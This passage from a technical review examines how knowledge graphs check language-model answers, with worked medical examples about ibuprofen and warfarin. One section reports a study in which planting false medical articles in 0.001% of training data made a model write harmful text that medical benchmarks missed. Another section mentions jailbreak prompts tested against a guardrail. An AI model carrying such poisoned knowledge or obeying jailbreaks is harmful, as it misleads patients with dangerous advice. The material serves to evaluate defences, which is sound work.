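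The example shows how a path constraint could do harm. Without a mask, 63.4% of the model's paths are invalid. Suppose half of those still lead to the correct answer, which seems plausible given how many correct CWQ answers came with invalid paths. The unconstrained model is then right about 68% of the time, including the 36% of the time it follows path B. The masked model is right 40% of the time if its answers follow its paths. It would therefore make nearly twice as many mistakes as the unconstrained model, even though all of its paths would be valid.

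Nguyen and colleagues tested only a very mild reasoning constraint, which forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". It generally improved accuracy in mathematics, but lowered it by 6.6% for one model on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. None of their tasks used a graph, and a graph constraint fixes every step of the written path, not just an opening phrase. The closest direct evidence is GCR's own ablation on CWQ, where the constraint strongly affected the validity of the paths but had almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers.

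## How is a finished answer checked against a graph?

A program can also let the model write freely and check the answer once it is complete. The program needs only the text, so this works with commercial models whose token scores are hidden. But because the answer is ordinary prose, the program has to identify the claims in it and the graph entries they refer to before it can look anything up.

### From a sentence to a verdict

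Suppose a chatbot writes, "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin." Checking this against the earlier medical graph takes five steps:

1. Claim extraction splits the answer into single claims. This sentence contains one, (ibuprofen, is safe with, warfarin).
2. Entity linking finds the graph's entries for ibuprofen and warfarin.
3. Relation matching finds the relations in the graph that bear on the claim. The graph has no relation called *is safe with*, so the program must know that *interacts with* counts against it.
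4. A search for a triple or path between the two entities finds (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin).
5. The program compares this triple with the claim and returns the verdict "contradicted".

Matching the relation is the hardest part of this example. The graph has no rule that interacting drugs are unsafe together, and some real interactions are harmless. Someone has to supply that rule, or a language model has to guess it. Without it, the program can find only that the graph connects the two drugs, and it could wrongly count that connection as support for the claim.

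| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen interacts with an anticoagulant | ibuprofen → interacts with → warfarin → is a → anticoagulant | Supported |
| Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | ibuprofen → interacts with → warfarin | Contradicted |
| Paracetamol is safe with warfarin | Nothing relevant | Unknown |

The program has to assess how good a path is, because most pairs of entities in a large graph are connected by some indirect path. A program that accepted any path would get the paracetamol claim wrong, because it could treat the chain from paracetamol to pain to ibuprofen to warfarin as evidence.

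Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, do this with a score. Their system, FAITH, uses GPT-4o to extract claims and UMLS to link them, which lets it match spellings such as "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis". It then takes the shortest path between the two entities. If that path $p$ has $k$ entities and relations $r_1, \ldots, r_{k-1}$, and the claim $t$ has the relation $\hat{r}$, FAITH measures how similar the relations are in meaning:

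$$S(p,t) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \cos(r_i, \hat{r})$$

Here $\cos$ compares the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to the two relation names. The full score also penalizes paths through very general entities, such as pain, and favours relations that often occur together. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score indicates a contradiction.

Zhou and colleagues added the similarity measure because *indication* and *contraindication* can both link a drug directly to a disease, so path length doesn't distinguish them. However, such measures tend to rate opposites as fairly similar, because people use opposites in similar contexts. Averaging the similarities along a path can also underrate a path that proves the claim. If *interacts with* has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.2 to *is a*, the path from ibuprofen to anticoagulant scores only 0.6, although it establishes that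 ibuprofen interacts with an anticoagulant.

To test the scores, Zhou and colleagues asked clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. FAITH found 59% of the marked claims (recall), and 65% of the claims it picked out were marked ones (precision). In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among the five with the lowest scores. The scores are accurate enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but not to delete claims automatically.

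### Correcting a draft

*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of check to rewrite answers. In one example, a user asks for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. ChatGPT's draft correctly names Nicolas Chopin but gives his birthday as June 17, 1771. The paper's method, KGR, extracts both claims, retrieves triples about the people from Wikidata and finds the date April 15, 1771. The model then revises its draft. A system that looked up only the entities in the question would have searched for Frédéric and might never have retrieved his father's birthday.

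Some errors appear only after a correction. ChatGPT was asked which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. It answered that he died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. KGR changed Moscow to Rome, so the draft then described Rome as the capital of a Russian district. A second round changed the district to Lazio.

Guan and colleagues tested KGR on about 50 questions from each of three question sets. These are the percentages of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the reference answer:

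| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 22.0 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 10.0 | 53.1 | 24.5 |
| Wikidata facts retrieved for the question | 54.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| KGR | 58.0 | 53.1 | 32.7 |

Access to Wikidata clearly helped with the simple questions. There is much less evidence that checking the draft is better than looking up facts for the question, since KGR led by only two or three questions in each set. On Mintaka, ChatGPT did equally well by reasoning step by step without a graph. The experiments used 2023 models, and today's models would start from a much higher baseline.

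KGR uses a language model for every step except the lookup. The model identifies the draft's claims, selects the relevant entities and triples, and checks whether the triples agree with the draft. The comparison therefore depends on the model, even though Wikidata is an independent source. Guan and colleagues found that most failures came from choosing entities and selecting facts. For example, the model would look up common words such as "films" or "apple" and retrieve many useless triples.

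### FactKG, a benchmark with the linking done

In 2023, researchers had few ways to compare checkers that used a graph. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) therefore released *FactKG*, a set of 108,000 claims based on DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. The claims require five types of reasoning, which the medical graph can illustrate:

- One-hop: "Ibuprofen treats pain."
- Conjunction: "Ibuprofen treats pain and interacts with warfarin."
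- Existence: "Ibuprofen interacts with something."
- Multi-hop: "Ibuprofen interacts with an anticoagulant."
- Negation: "Ibuprofen does not treat pain."

Checking a claim in FactKG is easier than checking a chatbot's answer. *Fact or Fiction?* (2024) explains that every claim comes with a list of the entities it mentions, under their names in the graph, so a system can skip entity linking. Each claim is also either true or false, so a checker never has to answer "unknown". Nor does it have to split a long answer into claims.

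Later systems improved on the early results. FactGenius has a language model filter the possible connections, then compares relation names letter by letter to catch near matches. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports that it improved F1 by 12%. *ClaimPKG* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) reports accuracy 9 to 12 percentage points above strong earlier methods on a sample of 2,000 test claims. The two gains use different measures and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

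ClaimPKG combines a check with the constrained decoding described earlier. A small language model first rewrites the claim as triples, and a prefix tree restricts the entity names it can write to those in the graph. If the claim refers to an entity without naming it, the model writes a placeholder. For example, "The painkiller that interacts with warfarin treats pain" would become (unknown, interacts with, warfarin) and (unknown, treats, pain). The program then looks for entities that could replace the placeholder. Ibuprofen scores higher than paracetamol because it is linked to both warfarin and pain, while paracetamol is linked only to pain. Finally, a larger language model reads the retrieved triples and gives a verdict with reasons.

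The prefix tree ensures that every name the small model writes is in the graph, but the name may still be wrong. If a claim is about a drug missing from the graph, the model can only write another entity's name or a placeholder. FactKG can't be used to measure how often this would happen, because all of its claims are about entities in DBpedia.

### Turning the answer itself into a graph

Some systems described as checking answers with a knowledge graph have no reference graph. They turn the answer into triples and compare these with a source text, such as the article the model was meant to summarize.

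*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model, Claude 2, to rewrite an answer as triples. A natural language inference model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compares each triple with the source. If it gives any triple a probability above 0.5 of being unsupported, *GraphEval* flags the whole answer and reports that triple.

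GraphEval uses the graph to divide the answer into pieces. The graph adds no knowledge, so GraphEval can detect departures from the source but not errors in the source. If a patient leaflet wrongly listed ibuprofen as safe with warfarin, a summary repeating the mistake would pass GraphEval, but a check against the medical graph would catch it. However, GraphEval can check claims that no existing graph covers, if the source covers them.

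Sansford and colleagues tested three inference models on news summaries, with and without first splitting the summaries into triples. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Inference model | SummEval | QAGS-C | QAGS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
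| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The average gain, weighted by dataset size, was 6.2 points. Almost all of it came from SummEval and QAGS-C, whose summaries averaged 63 and 49 words. QAGS-X summaries averaged only 18 words and often had little to split. The strongest inference model gained less than the others on SummEval, which suggests that splitting partly compensates for a weak inference model.

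Flagging an answer because of a single bad triple causes more false alarms as answers get longer. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of good triples, independently of one another, it would flag about 40% of correct answers containing ten triples ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). A developer could raise the threshold for long answers, but would then miss more real errors.

Sansford and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the flagged triples and put the corrections back into the summary. By their count, this fixed 54% to 70% of the detected errors, depending on the dataset and the inference model. However, the detector that found the errors also checked the corrections, so a rewrite that was still wrong but passed the detector would count as a success. They acknowledge this and call the errors "believed corrected".

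### KEA Explain and the problem of flagging everything

In *KEA Explain*, Haskins and Adams (2025) turn an answer into a graph and compare it with either triples from Wikidata or a second graph that a language model has built from a source text.

Rather than checking each triple separately, KEA Explain compares the two graphs as wholes. It first gives similar names, such as "Paris" and "capital of France", a shared label. It then applies the Weisfeiler–Lehman method, which repeatedly updates each entity's label to include the labels of its neighbours. If $\phi(G)$ lists how often each label occurs in graph $G$ over all the rounds, the similarity of two graphs is

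$$k(G, G') = \langle \phi(G), \phi(G') \rangle,$$

scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer gives Rome as the capital of France and the reference gives Paris. At first, the two graphs share the label "France". After one round, France's label includes Rome in one graph and Paris in the other, so the labels no longer match. The system flags an answer as a hallucination if the similarity falls below a threshold.

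Haskins and Adams tested the Wikidata version of KEA Explain on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, of which 73% contained an inaccuracy. It caught 98.4% of the inaccurate sentences, but its F1 of 0.841 was slightly below the 0.844 that a program would have scored by flagging every sentence. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.523, which implies that it approved about 6% of the accurate sentences. SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers from the same model and looks for disagreements, scored an F1 of 0.879 without using a graph.

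Haskins and Adams attribute the false alarms to obscure people and things that the program couldn't find in Wikidata or matched to the wrong entry. KEA Explain lowers its score when it finds no match, so it treats missing evidence as evidence of an error. FAITH instead leaves claims out of its score when it can't link their entities. KEA Explain would therefore tend to flag an answer full of obscure claims as false, whereas FAITH would ignore most of it and score the rest. A reader can't tell from either score how much of the answer the program checked.

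KEA Explain did better at comparing summaries with their source articles, with a balanced accuracy of 0.761 on SummEval and 0.711 on QAGS-C. The SummEval result is not directly comparable with GraphEval's because the two studies used different cutoffs for consistency. Human judges had rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and Haskins and Adams counted a 4 as consistent, while Sansford and colleagues required a 5. Haskins and Adams also used the threshold that worked best on each dataset, ranging from 0.15 to 0.5, which someone using the system on new material would not know in advance. Even with the threshold tuned to SummEval, only 28% of the summaries it flagged there were inconsistent, because few summaries in the dataset counted as inconsistent.

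KEA Explain is distinctive in trying to explain each alarm. It looks for a pair of triples that agree in two places and differ in the third, such as (France, capital, Rome) and (France, capital, Paris), and has a language model describe the difference. In a check of 20 explanations, those for the most serious errors averaged 4.85 out of 5 and those for the mildest averaged 3.15. This matching rule suits relations that allow only one value, but it would mislead for a relation such as *treats*, since ibuprofen treats both pain and fever.

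### Checking which entity the model chose

All the systems so far start with prose. In question answering over a graph, the model instead chooses its answer from the graph's entities, so the checker doesn't have to split prose or link names. It still has to determine whether the model chose the right entity, and *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) trains a small neural network to do this.

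Giving a model a graph doesn't ensure that it uses the graph. The model may answer from parametric knowledge or misread the relations in the graph. In one paper's main experiments, Llama 4 Scout could return only entities from the part of the graph that it had received. Even so, 49% of its answers were wrong on WebQSP and about 72% on both CWQ and PUGG, a Polish question set based on Wikidata. Misreading the graph also produces wrong answers, and some correct answers were missing from the retrieved part, so these figures don't show how many errors came from parametric knowledge.

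Suppose the question is "Which painkiller interacts with warfarin?" and the model answers "paracetamol". KG-Guard adds a node for the question and links it to warfarin, the entity the question mentions. It then describes each node by a list of numbers, most of which represent the meaning of the node's name. The rest record whether the question mentions the node, whether the model proposed it as an answer, and whether it is the added question node.

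The network then updates every node twice, each time combining its numbers with those of its neighbours. After two rounds, the numbers for ibuprofen can reflect both warfarin and the question node beyond it. Paracetamol is three hops from warfarin, so no information from warfarin or the question node reaches it. A small classifier then takes the numbers for the proposed answer and the question, and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

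KG-Guard learns these judgments from examples labelled by whether the proposed answer is in the benchmark's list of correct answers. It returns a probability without searching for a supporting triple or giving a reason that a pharmacist could inspect. It therefore lacks much of the readability that makes graphs attractive for oversight.

Sawczyn and colleagues report these F1 scores for detecting wrong answers:

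| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Flagging every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, shown the graph and the model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |

KG-Guard clearly beats flagging every answer on WebQSP, but on PUGG its F1 score is only 0.8 points higher than that baseline's. F1 understates KG-Guard's value on PUGG, because its probabilities rank wrong answers above right ones fairly well. Its average precision across all thresholds is about 90%, compared with 72% for a detector that can't tell wrong answers from right ones.

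A version of KG-Guard that was given only the question, without the graph or the proposed answer, scored 70.8 on WebQSP, 83.0 on CWQ and 81.7 on PUGG. Much of the performance on CWQ and PUGG may therefore come from recognizing questions that the language model tends to get wrong. The graph contributes much more on WebQSP.

KG-Guard's advantage over a general-purpose model also depends on the system being checked. When Sawczyn and colleagues switched the answering system to G-Retriever, which fine-tunes a model to select answers, GPT-5-mini beat every version of KG-Guard on all three datasets. KG-Guard takes far less compute to run, with 2.5 million trained parameters on top of an existing text encoder, but it needs new labelled examples and retraining for each answering system.

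KG-Guard's flags can help improve answers. When Sawczyn and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout the list of flagged answers and let it retry up to five times, the F1 of its answers rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points, with most of the gain coming from the first retry. The model still couldn't recover a correct answer that was missing from its part of the graph, and KG-Guard still flagged an answer for a substantial share of questions after the last attempt.

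### How errors compound

A check that begins with prose can fail at any of its steps. As an illustration, suppose extraction is right 95% of the time, linking 90% and relation matching 85%. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that pass through all three correctly is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 0.73.$$

The overall figure depends less on whether errors are independent than on whether the percentages count claims or entities. If the same difficult sentences caused all the errors, 85% of claims would be processed correctly, and if no two errors fell on the same claim, 70% would. A claim usually names two entities, so if linking is right for 90% of entities rather than 90% of claims, both links are right for only 81% of claims and the overall figure falls to 65%. Even at 73% per claim, a program would handle every claim correctly in only about 4% of ten-claim answers.

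Linking errors mostly make true claims look unsupported, because a wrongly linked claim will rarely match a triple by chance. Systems that treat unsupported claims as errors then raise false alarms, and systems that skip them check less of the answer than they appear to.

Measured error rates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), which uses a language model to build graphs from text, reports an accuracy of 0.726 for entities and 0.810 for relations. Completeness was 0.669 and 0.725, so the method missed roughly a third of the entities and over a quarter of the relations. Two PhD students compared 200 extracted entities and 200 extracted relations with the original text and judged 97% and 95.5% to be consistent with it. They checked only what the model had extracted, so they could not detect omissions. Omissions are especially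 dangerous when checking answers, because the program can't flag a false claim it never extracted.

Guan and colleagues measured how well several tools identify the entities that a check needs to look up:

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wikifier | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| spaCy | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Language model | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| All three combined | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The language model did best overall, but it missed 40% of the necessary entities, and over half of the entities it chose were unnecessary. The tools together found more of the necessary entities but also more unnecessary ones. This test measured which entities a tool selects, which is harder than matching a given name to its entry. The figures date from 2023, and newer models may do much better.

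*AutoSchemaKG* (2025) tested a whole system, in which an automatically built graph of Wikipedia helped a language model find false passages in chatbot answers. Balanced accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the F1 for finding errors was 30.5%. The system still did better than the other retrieval methods it tested with Wikipedia, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the task was.

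### What a triple leaves out

Extraction can also lose information while following its instructions perfectly. Consider two sentences:

- "Paracetamol is safe with warfarin at low doses."
- "Paracetamol is safe with warfarin at any dose."

The second sentence is dangerous advice, because regular high doses of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect. A program that extracts only two entities and a relation turns both sentences into (paracetamol, is safe with, warfarin). Any check based only on that triple must give both sentences the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them even with a larger graph or a better search.

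GraphEval's prompt partly addresses this problem. It includes the instruction "Do not split up related information into separate triples", because splitting could change the meaning. One of its examples puts an entire comparison into the relation: (Italy, had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than, China). The safe sentence could similarly become (paracetamol, is safe at low doses with, warfarin). This works for GraphEval because a language model compares the triple with a source text and can read the condition inside the relation. A reference graph is unlikely to contain a relation called *is safe at low doses with*, so a program searching the graph would have to split the phrase again.

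A graph can store the condition separately, for example in a Wikidata qualifier. Another solution is to give the whole fact its own entry and link each part to it:

- (interaction 1, first drug, paracetamol)
- (interaction 1, second drug, warfarin)
- (interaction 1, dose, high)
- (interaction 1, effect, increased bleeding risk)

A checker can now distinguish the two sentences if it also extracts the dose from the answer and matches it to the graph. When an answer recommends "two tablets four times a day", the checker has to work out whether that is a high dose. Each added part is another chance to make a mistake. If a checker handled each part correctly 95% of the time, independently, it would get an entire three-part fact right 86% of the time and an entire five-part fact right 77% of the time.

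The checkers discussed here make little use of these richer facts. Sansford and colleagues state that GraphEval doesn't use attached properties. Haskins and Adams mention Wikidata's qualifiers as an advantage, but their checker, KEA Explain, represents an answer's claims as plain triples, which have no separate part to compare with a qualifier.

Exceptions are harder to store than doses or dates. "Avoid ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor is monitoring you" could be stored as a fact with an extra part labelled "exception". But a program checking an answer also needs a rule that the exception reverses the advice for some patients, and information about whether the person asking is one of them, which may not appear in the answer.

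## Can a graph work as a guardrail in use?

When a check serves as a guardrail, an error it misses can reach a patient, and a false alarm can withhold good advice. A 2025 study of medical models in *Nature Medicine* reported enough detail to estimate how often each would happen.

### Screening a poisoned medical model

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how medical misinformation planted in training data affects a model. They trained models on The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, after replacing a small part of it with false medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly one million out of about 105 billion, was enough to make a 4-billion-parameter model write significantly more harmful text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions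 rose by 4.8%.

Standard tests did not reveal the damage. TechSpot quotes the team as finding that the poisoned models performed comparably to clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, which consist of multiple-choice questions drawn from medical exams and research abstracts. The benchmarks probably missed the damage because their questions range across medicine, while the false articles covered a limited set of topics.

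Alber and colleagues also tried to repair a poisoned model. They told it to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of this significantly reduced the harmful output. However, the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on an ordinary chatbot.

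Their alternative was to leave the model alone and screen what it wrote. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sets out the procedure:

1. GPT-4 extracts medical triples from the passage.
2. A smaller language model finds the concepts and relation in the graph that are closest in meaning to each triple, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program discards the inexact ones.
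3. The program looks up the resulting triple and marks it false if the graph doesn't contain it.
4. If the original statement was negative, the program reverses the verdict.

The graph was BIOS, which software had compiled from articles in the PubMed database. After removing synonyms, Alber and colleagues kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples.

The fourth step is necessary because medical graphs contain few negative facts. For example, the program matches "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to the triple (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke). BIOS doesn't contain that triple, so the program first marks the triple false, then reverses the verdict and correctly accepts the sentence.

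This amounts to a closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the graph as false. A true statement is therefore flagged if the graph lacks it, and a false reassurance such as "Paracetamol does not interact with warfarin" can pass if the graph lacks the interaction.

### How often an alarm is right

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 of 85.7%. Since F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, these two figures determine the precision:

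$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{2 \times 0.919 - 0.857} \approx 0.80$$

About four in five alarms were therefore right. But this figure depends on how many of the test passages were harmful, and the supplement's accuracy figure of 78.1% makes it possible to work that out. If a share $\pi$ of the passages was harmful, the screen missed $0.081\pi$ and raised false alarms on about $0.225\pi$. Together these must equal the 21.9% of passages it got wrong, so $\pi$ is about 0.71. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) gives the size of the test as 1,000 passages, which implies roughly these counts:

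| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 657 | 161 |
| Passed | 58 | 124 |

The screen flagged 161 of 285 acceptable passages, or 56%. Its precision looked high mainly because most of the passages were harmful. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 of about 83%, less than 3 points below the screen's.

A medical chatbot in ordinary use should produce far fewer harmful answers. If the screen catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable ones, its precision is

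$$P = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The supplement also reports results for a version labelled "manual", presumably because people extracted the triples instead of GPT-4. The same arithmetic implies that half of the passages in that test were harmful and that the screen wrongly flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. If these rates held elsewhere, the share of alarms that were right would fall steeply as harm became rarer:

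| Share of answers that are harmful | Right alarms, automatic extraction | Right alarms, manual extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 81% |
| 10% | 15% | 32% |
| 2% | 3% | 8% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful. The automatic version would flag about 18 of them, along with about 553 acceptable answers. Only about 0.4% of the answers it passed would be harmful, compared with 2% before screening, but it would pass fewer than half of all answers. The rates in use could be better or worse, because ordinary chatbot answers may differ from the test passages in length, subject and style.

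### Where the false alarms come from

In one experiment, Alber and colleagues took true triples directly from the graph and made false ones by shuffling their parts. On these triples, the screen had a precision of 100% and a recall of 98.8%. The test involved no prose, and every true triple was in the graph. The lookup therefore works almost perfectly, and most of the screen's errors on prose must come from extracting triples, matching them to the graph, or facts that the graph lacks.

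The supplement's figures imply that, on real passages, the screen rejected about 48% of acceptable triples. The number of claims in long answers can't explain this, because the screen rejects triples before the program combines them into a verdict on the passage.

The choice of graph also mattered. When Alber and colleagues replaced BIOS with UMLS, recall rose from 91.9% to 94.5%, but the screen wrongly flagged about 92% of acceptable passages. Comparing the two graphs only on recall would therefore favor the worse one. UMLS links different names for the same concept very well, but it captured only about 11% of the true relationships in this test. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. Zhou and colleagues also used UMLS in FAITH, but FAITH scores indirect paths and doesn't reject a claim merely because the exact triple is missing.

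Better matching, which handled negation and preferred exact matches, raised the F1 for individual triples from 77.1% to 80.4%. A list of incompatible relations, such as *may treat* and *contraindicated in*, added only 0.1 points. Alber and colleagues left the list out of the final system because people would have to write the rules by hand, which becomes impractical for graphs with many relations.

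NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes the screen as independent of the model it checks, easy to run on consumer hardware and able to work in near real time in a simulation. The screen is largely independent of the model, since it needs only the text. However, the reported results depend on GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A hospital that wanted to keep the whole process on its own computers would need another extractor and have to measure the error rates again.

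### Tests with clinicians and patients' records

Other medical research reports benefits from graphs, though much of it doesn't test guardrails. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies published up to April 2025, 12 of which used knowledge graphs. It reports that graphs reduced hallucinations by 25% to 45% in specialized medical question answering, with larger gains on factual questions than on those requiring reasoning. This range covers systems that check finished answers as well as systems that retrieve facts from a graph or use it to guide reasoning. The review did not pool the results statistically because the studies measured different things. Many of the 44 studies took place in controlled settings, and only 11 were rated high quality.

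*HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) goes further than most papers towards clinical use. It describes a system that examines photographs of the retina and writes a report, mainly to detect eye damage caused by diabetes. Its graph contains 47,832 entities and 156,294 triples from clinical guidelines and published literature. The system retrieves relevant triples, writes five candidate reports and picks the one with the highest score. The score combines the report's probability under the model, its agreement with the image and its similarity to evidence in the graph. The system is only a limited filter, because it returns the highest-scoring report even if all five are wrong.

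Wu and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 22.2%, compared with 38.4% for LLaVA-Med, an earlier medical model. The rate rose to 29.8% when they removed the graph. These figures are hard to interpret because the graph was also used to identify hallucinations. A claim counted as a hallucination if it did not agree closely enough with the image and had no supporting path in the graph. Training and selection both favoured agreement with the same graph, so some of the improvement may come from reports matching the graph more closely without being more accurate.

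The tests with clinicians are stronger evidence that the reports improved. Five ophthalmologists rated 200 responses from HalluciGuard-Eye and 200 from MedRAG, a competing system. HalluciGuard-Eye averaged 4.26 out of 5 for accuracy, and MedRAG averaged 3.72. Wu and colleagues then ran both systems on past examinations of 512 patients. HalluciGuard-Eye identified 88.9% of the eyes that needed referral, and MedRAG 85.0%. Serious hallucinations, which could delay a referral or prompt unnecessary urgent treatment, appeared in 8.5% of HalluciGuard-Eye's reports and 14.4% of MedRAG's. MedRAG also uses a knowledge graph, so this comparison doesn't show how much a graph helps.

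In a separate experiment, 24 ophthalmologists judged 480 written cases with and without the system's help:

| | Unaided | With HalluciGuard-Eye |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needing referral who were identified | 86.9% | 92.7% |
| Patients not needing referral who were identified | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| Serious decision errors | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| Median reading time | 52 seconds | 42 seconds |

The doctors did better with the system, but the experiment included no version without a graph, so the gain may come mostly from having a second reader of any kind. The patient study was retrospective and the experiment used written cases, so neither shows what happens when a hospital relies on the system for patients currently in its care.

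A graph of general medical facts also doesn't contain facts about a particular patient. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" may be fine for one person but dangerous for another who takes warfarin. *DOSSIER* joins the patient's record to a general medical graph, which includes triples such as (warfarin, is a, blood thinner). A program can then check the claim "This patient takes a blood thinner" against a record that mentions only warfarin. To protect privacy, the system never sends the record to a language model. The model receives the claim's medical concepts and the layout of the database, and writes a query that other software runs on the record.

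There is little evidence from routine care. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 223 studies of medical systems that plan, use tools or work in several steps, and concludes that the research remains largely confined to benchmarks and controlled evaluations. The published results for Alber and colleagues' screen also come from a controlled evaluation, which used simulated attacks on models the team had trained itself.

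### Rules about harm

A guardrail's graph can also hold rules about harmful content instead of medical facts. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses such a graph to check requests to a language model and the model's answers. The graph contains categories of content, and its links are rules stating that one category implies another. For example, "self-harm/instructions" implies "self-harm", which implies "unsafe".

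Ordinary trained classifiers first estimate the probability $p_i$ that a text $x$ belongs to each category, including "unsafe". The system then considers every possible combination $\mu$ of yes and no across the categories. It gives each combination the weight

$$F(\mu \mid x) = \prod_i p_i^{\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i} \; \exp\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[\mu \text{ satisfies rule } j]\Big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $w_j$ is the strength of rule $j$. The first part measures how well the combination agrees with the classifiers, and the second rewards it for obeying the rules. The final probability that the text is unsafe is the total weight of all combinations with "unsafe" set to yes, divided by the total weight of all combinations.

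Suppose the classifiers give a probability of 0.8 to "self-harm" but only 0.4 to "unsafe". The only rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", is strong enough to quadruple the weight of any combination that satisfies it.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Weight from classifiers | Obeys the rule? | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | Yes | 1.28 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Yes | 0.32 |
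| No | No | 0.12 | Yes | 0.48 |

The probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.4 to (1.28 + 0.32) / 2.56 = 0.625, which crosses a threshold of 0.5. In Kang and Li's example, the rules raise it from 0.48 to 0.63.

The number of combinations doubles with every category, so Kang and Li also built a version that groups related categories and reasons about one group at a time. It performed about as well as the original in 6% of the reasoning time. They could learn the rules' strengths from simulated scores, without human-labelled texts.

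R²-Guard had an average precision across thresholds of 0.869 on six datasets, compared with 0.772 for LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail model. A more informative baseline, which used the same classifiers as R²-Guard but simply took the highest score from any category, reached 0.816, so the rules added about 0.05. Kang and Li emphasize a 30.2% improvement over LlamaGuard on the ToxicChat dataset, but the highest-score method achieved most of that improvement too.

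The R²-Guard paper also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past safety checks. R²-Guard detected about 99% of harmful prompts across one group of attacks, while the highest-score method detected 75%. However, every prompt in the test was harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test also used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Rules that raise probabilities will catch more harmful prompts at that threshold, but they may also flag more harmless ones. The earlier datasets included harmless texts, but not these attacks.

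The rules can't compensate for classifiers that miss unsafe content. If the example's two probabilities were both 0.05, applying the rule would leave the probability of "unsafe" at about 0.05. R²-Guard also has no medical facts to check claims against. "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" contains no abusive language or sign of self-harm, so it could pass unless someone added a category for dangerous medical advice and trained a classifier to recognize it. Kang and Li acknowledge that people must specify the categories and the connections between them.

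### Checking an action before it happens

Some language models act as agents, using software tools to do things such as send messages or change records. The first step is easier for a guardrail that checks these actions than for one that checks prose. An agent's request to a tool already contains the action and its details in a fixed format, so the guardrail doesn't need to extract claims from sentences.

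*SecureGARD* (2026) describes an ontology that links each action to the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. A separate set of verified facts records the current situation. Before each tool call, the system compares the action's required conditions with those facts and runs only actions it classifies as ready.

Suppose a medical agent tries to order ibuprofen. The ontology could require that the agent has retrieved the patient's medication list and that the list contains no anticoagulant. If the agent hasn't retrieved the list, it must do that first. If the list includes warfarin, an anticoagulant, the order stays blocked. SecureGARD can revise its stored requirements for actions as it runs, but these revisions can't allow the agent to take new kinds of action.

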